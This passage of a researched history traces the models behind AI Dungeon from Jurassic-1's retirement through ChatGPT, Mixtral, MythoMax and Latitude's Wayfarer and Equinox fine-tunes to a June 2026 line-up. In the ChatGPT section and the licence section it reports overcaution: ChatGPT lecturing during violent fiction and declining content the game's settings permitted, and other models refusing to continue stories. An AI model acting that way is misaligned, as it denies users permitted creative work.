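AI21 Labs retired every Jurassic-1 model on 1 June 2023, less than two years after launching the first of them. In *Transitioning to Jurassic-2* (2023), Shinan told AI21's customers to move to the newer Jurassic-2 models and train new custom versions as soon as possible. Customers who used the standard models had to do little more than change an address in their software. Fine-tuned models had to be retrained, which AI21 offered to do free until the retirement date.

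Dragon moved from Grande to Jurassic-2 Mid. Latitude introduced "Dragon J2 v2.1" in the 24 August 2023 entry of its change log, *AI Versions and Updates*. The new version was meant to reduce repetition and stock phrases, and Latitude reported that it did 5–10% better in blind tests than the version then in use. AI21 had retired Jurassic-1 almost three months earlier, so both versions probably ran on Jurassic-2, and the test gives little evidence of how Jurassic-2 compared with Jurassic-1.

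Griffin, which ran on the open-weight GPT-J, had no such deadline. Latitude updated Griffin with new fine-tuning on 31 August 2023 but kept the same underlying model. That December, Latitude still described a 13-billion-parameter model as twice Griffin's size. Griffin was dependable for free players but was falling behind newer models.

### ChatGPT as one option among several

OpenAI's technology returned to the game in 2023, less than two years after Latitude had moved its paid tier away from OpenAI. On 6 October, according to Latitude's *Product Updates*, the company changed the default for new subscribers from Dragon to ChatGPT in the test version of the game. The change reached the live version five days later.

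This time Latitude bought access from Microsoft, which ran the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT on its Azure cloud service. Latitude's *About our Premium AI Models* gives privacy and security as the main reasons, and says that Microsoft did not pass players' text to OpenAI. Players still had to trust an outside company with their stories, but no longer OpenAI, the company at the centre of the 2021 dispute.

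Latitude also applied ChatGPT's content restrictions only to ChatGPT. According to Latitude's *Understanding AI Dungeon System Settings*, ChatGPT worked only with the Safe and Moderate settings, while other models could also use Mature. Players could choose a backup model to write the reply when ChatGPT would not, and could turn on notifications for when this happened. The arrangement resembled the rerouting of August 2021, except that players now chose both the main model and the backup. The October update fixed a fault that had let players combine ChatGPT with the Mature setting.

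In his 2024 review for Game Industry News, Breeden found ChatGPT more refined than Dragon and better at keeping a story consistent, but it interrupted violent scenes with lectures about the sanctity of life, and he thought even a kiss might trigger one. In 2021, a supplier's rules on sex and violence had threatened the whole game, but by 2023 players who disliked such rules could pick another model from a menu.

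### MythoMax, Mixtral and Tiefighter

On 19 December 2023 Latitude opened early access to two open-weight models, and both left testing on 16 January 2024. MythoMax, available to everyone, was a version of Meta's Llama 2 tuned for storytelling, with 13 billion parameters. Mixtral, for subscribers, came from the French company Mistral AI and had 46.7 billion parameters. Tiefighter, another free 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, followed on 20 February.

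Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model. It contains several groups of parameters, called experts, and sends each token through only some of them. The whole model must fit in the processors' memory, but each token takes much less computation than in an ordinary model of the same size. This makes replies faster and cheaper.

Latitude used OctoAI, a company that ran open-weight models for customers, instead of running Mixtral itself. In *Latitude Games lowers costs by 5x and unlocks new game experiences* (2024), Mohan and Walton write that Mixtral reached players ten days after Mistral announced it and soon handled most of the game's turns. Latitude again depended on another company, but any other host could offer Mixtral, unlike Jurassic-1.

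The fivefold saving in the title is hard to interpret because Mohan and Walton present it in one place as a fall in Latitude's costs after the switch and in another as a comparison with "the ChatGPT (GPT 4) model". The ChatGPT option in AI Dungeon was GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 Turbo joined the public line-up only four days after the post. Neither version of the claim compares Mixtral with Dragon. The post is also an advertisement for OctoAI, so it is better evidence that Mixtral was cheap than that the saving was fivefold.

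### How players compared the new models with Griffin and Dragon

Latitude soon decided to make MythoMax the default free model. It reported in *Making MythoMax the main free model in AI Dungeon* that over 80% of survey respondents preferred MythoMax and Tiefighter as their free models, and that six times as many players were using those two as were using Griffin. In direct preference tests, players chose MythoMax's replies 50% more often than Griffin's, or about 60% to 40% if every test compared just those two and had no ties. Latitude also said that MythoMax was beating Dragon in its evaluations, but gave no figure. In its description of its premium models, the company reported that over 75% of survey respondents preferred Mixtral to the others.

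These are Latitude's own figures, published without sample sizes, and keen players may have been more likely to answer the surveys. The usage count is more persuasive because Latitude said it was changing the default to help players who did not know about the newer models, which suggests that many of those using MythoMax or Tiefighter had chosen to switch. But the count compares the combined use of two new models with that of one old one, and some players may only have been trying the new models out.

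The preference tests have a different weakness. According to *What is “Improve the AI”?*, Latitude occasionally asks players who opt in to choose the best of several replies. If the MythoMax figures came from this system, they measure how good a single reply looked to volunteers, not whether the model kept details such as a character's name consistent over fifty turns.

Breeden's review covers longer play. He created several adventure stories and played them with Dragon, Mixtral and MythoMax. He clearly preferred Mixtral, especially for dialogue. MythoMax came close, although it sometimes repeated paragraphs as Griffin had. He found Dragon solid but still weak in the parts that resembled a game. One reviewer's taste is weak evidence by itself, but his ranking matches Latitude's figures and he was not selling a model. Both 2021 replacements had probably fallen behind open-weight models by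 early 2024.

### The end of OpenAI's text models in the game

On the day it added Tiefighter, Latitude also introduced OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo for its two most expensive subscriptions, Legend and Mythic. The model accepted up to 128,000 tokens of context, enough for almost any adventure. Latitude's *About our Ultra AI Models* lists the price as one credit (the game's paid currency) per 250 tokens of context, so filling the whole context would cost 512 credits per turn. Mythic subscribers got the first 1,000 tokens free, about as much as the 2020 version of Dragon could process.

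In April 2024 Latitude listed ChatGPT and GPT-4 Turbo alongside Griffin and Dragon. All four had gone by April 2025, when Latitude's *What are the different AI models in AI Dungeon?* listed text models only from other developers, though OpenAI's Dalle-3 remained as an option for making pictures. Low use is a plausible reason for removing the text models, since players had strongly preferred Mixtral, but Latitude may also have wanted to avoid the cost or the restrictions.

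By June 2026 Latitude had removed the special rule for ChatGPT from *Understanding AI Dungeon System Settings*. The three safety settings remained, as did Latitude's own filter for sexual content involving minors, which applies to every model. Players who think the filter has made a mistake can now press a button to continue, which sends the story anonymously for review. This is a small exception to the policy of keeping private stories out of review.

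### Wayfarer and the stories used to train it

Latitude had fine-tuned other developers' models since 2019, and in January 2025 it began publishing its fine-tuned models. The first was Wayfarer-12B, which Latitude made with Gryphe Padar, the independent developer behind MythoMax. They built it on the base version of Mistral NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter model. A base model has been trained to continue text but not yet to act as a chat assistant.

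Latitude wanted a narrator that would let the player fail, to counter what it calls "positivity bias", the tendency of language models to keep things pleasant. In an adventure game, this bias can mean that guards accept every excuse, enemies miss and the hero never dies.

FriendliAI, a company that runs models for customers, publishes Latitude's description of the training. The first of two stages used 180,000 examples of instructions and replies in a chat format. The second used an equal mix of text adventures and roleplay, both generated by language models, in samples of about 8,000 tokens.

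To produce the adventures, Latitude took scenarios that people had published on AI Dungeon and had two language models play them, one as the narrator and the other as the player. Neither model had access to the other's reasoning, so if the player planned to rob a merchant, the plan stayed hidden from the narrator until the robbery began. Latitude ran each scenario with five types of player, with different starting places and allegiances, to get five different stories. Each story ended after 8,000 tokens or when the main character died.

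Those deaths were an important part of the training. A model trained on stories in which the hero always survives learns to predict survival, so it will usually keep the hero alive. In the sample exchange that Latitude published with Wayfarer, the player peers into the darkness and a monster immediately eats them.

This method gave Latitude more control over its training text than it had in 2019, when it used unscreened stories. But a model trained on other models' writing can pick up their stylistic patterns, including phrases they use often. Latitude also trained Wayfarer only on second-person, present-tense stories, so it is less reliable in other styles.

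Latitude has not published a test of whether Wayfarer is less positive than other models, but its June 2026 list of the game's models, *AI Models and their Differences*, provides some indirect evidence. The list includes advice for players who want Wayfarer to stop creating conflict, with a warning that the advice may not work. The training therefore seems to have changed the model's behaviour, perhaps more than some players wanted.

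Latitude released *Wayfarer-12B* under Apache 2.0, the same permissive licence as GPT-J. The files in its repository total about 24.5 gigabytes, so one large graphics processor can hold them. Anyone can run the model without AI Dungeon, and Latitude can move it between hosts.

By April 2025, two of AI Dungeon's three free options were versions of Mistral NeMo, according to Latitude's *About Our Free AI Models*. Wayfarer Small was an updated Wayfarer, and Madness was a darker model by another developer. The third option, Dynamic Small, switched automatically between the free models.

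### From Wayfarer to Equinox

Latitude and Padar later made models for different kinds of story. Muse, also a version of NeMo, focuses on characters and relationships. Harbinger is for dangerous adventures and Hearthfire is for quiet scenes of everyday life; both use Mistral's 24-billion-parameter models. Wayfarer Large and Nova are versions of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

For Muse and Harbinger, Latitude added direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies, making the better reply more likely and the worse one less likely. The model therefore also learns what to avoid, whereas ordinary fine-tuning only shows it what to write. Latitude used the method to reduce clichés and repetition.

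Equinox-31B, from May 2026, is a version of Google's Gemma 4 that combines the two styles. According to Latitude's *Equinox-31B*, the company trained the model in two passes over a balanced mixture of harsh adventures from Wayfarer 2 and slower stories from Hearthfire. It also added a smaller set of third-person stories, which addresses one of the original Wayfarer's limitations.

Only subscribers can use Equinox in AI Dungeon, but anyone can download its parameters for free. Latitude also links to compressed copies that need less memory, and says it plans to keep releasing similar models. Subscribers are therefore paying for the game and the computers that run the model.

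### The line-up in June 2026

By June 2026, every text model Latitude named in its main list was open-weight or a version of an open-weight model. The models came from five developers.

| Base models | Developer | Examples in AI Dungeon | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo and Mistral Small | Mistral AI | Wayfarer Small 2, Muse, Harbinger, Hearthfire | 24 billion parameters |
| Llama 3 series | Meta | Nova, Wayfarer Large, Hermes 3 | 405 billion |
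| Gemma 4 | Google | Equinox, Gemma 31B | 31 billion |
| DeepSeek V3 and V4 series | DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Atlas | 1.6 trillion |
| GLM 4.6 and 5.1 | Z.ai | Raven, GLM 5.1 | 754 billion |

Free players could use DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, more than GPT-3. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 13 billion of them for each token, which helps explain how Latitude could afford to offer it. But free players got only about 2,000 tokens of context with it, roughly the same as with GPT-J in 2021, while the most expensive subscriptions allowed up to 128,000.

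Latitude also made long contexts cheaper to run by using caching. Some of the newer models can save the results of processing the unchanged part of a story and reuse them on the next turn. For Equinox, turning on caching doubles the context at most subscription levels. It also disables some of the scripts that players write to customise their adventures, probably because a script that changes earlier text makes the saved results useless.

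The models' licences differ in how much they restrict use. Mistral NeMo and Gemma 4 have the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.6 have the similarly permissive MIT licence. Meta's licence for Llama 3.3 includes an acceptable-use policy, so Nova and Wayfarer Large are subject to some of Meta's rules as well as Latitude's. A developer's preferences can also continue to affect how a model behaves. Latitude tells players that some models occasionally decline to continue a story because of their training, even when the game's own filter has not blocked anything.

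Outside companies still run at least some of the models. Latitude says it removes models from the game mainly because they get little use or because a provider retires them. An open-weight model can therefore disappear from AI Dungeon much as Jurassic-1 did, but Latitude can look for another host or rent machines to run it. Either is easy for a model of Wayfarer's size. At two bytes per parameter, DeepSeek V4 Pro would fill forty processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so the right to run it is of little use to a small company without a specialist host.

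Two popular options, Dynamic Small and Dynamic Large, switch at random between several models, which Latitude does not disclose. The company says it is always running experiments, so the mixtures change too often to list, and that it chooses models based on player feedback, engagement and retention. Switching can reduce repetition because the models have different tendencies. But players cannot tell which developer's model wrote a reply, and outsiders cannot confirm that every model in the mixture is open-weight.

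Latitude still uses hosted models outside AI Dungeon. In April 2026 it launched an expanded test version of its Voyage platform. Outlook Respawn's *Design Your Own World* (2026) reports that Voyage uses Google's Gemini models, whose parameters are not available to download.
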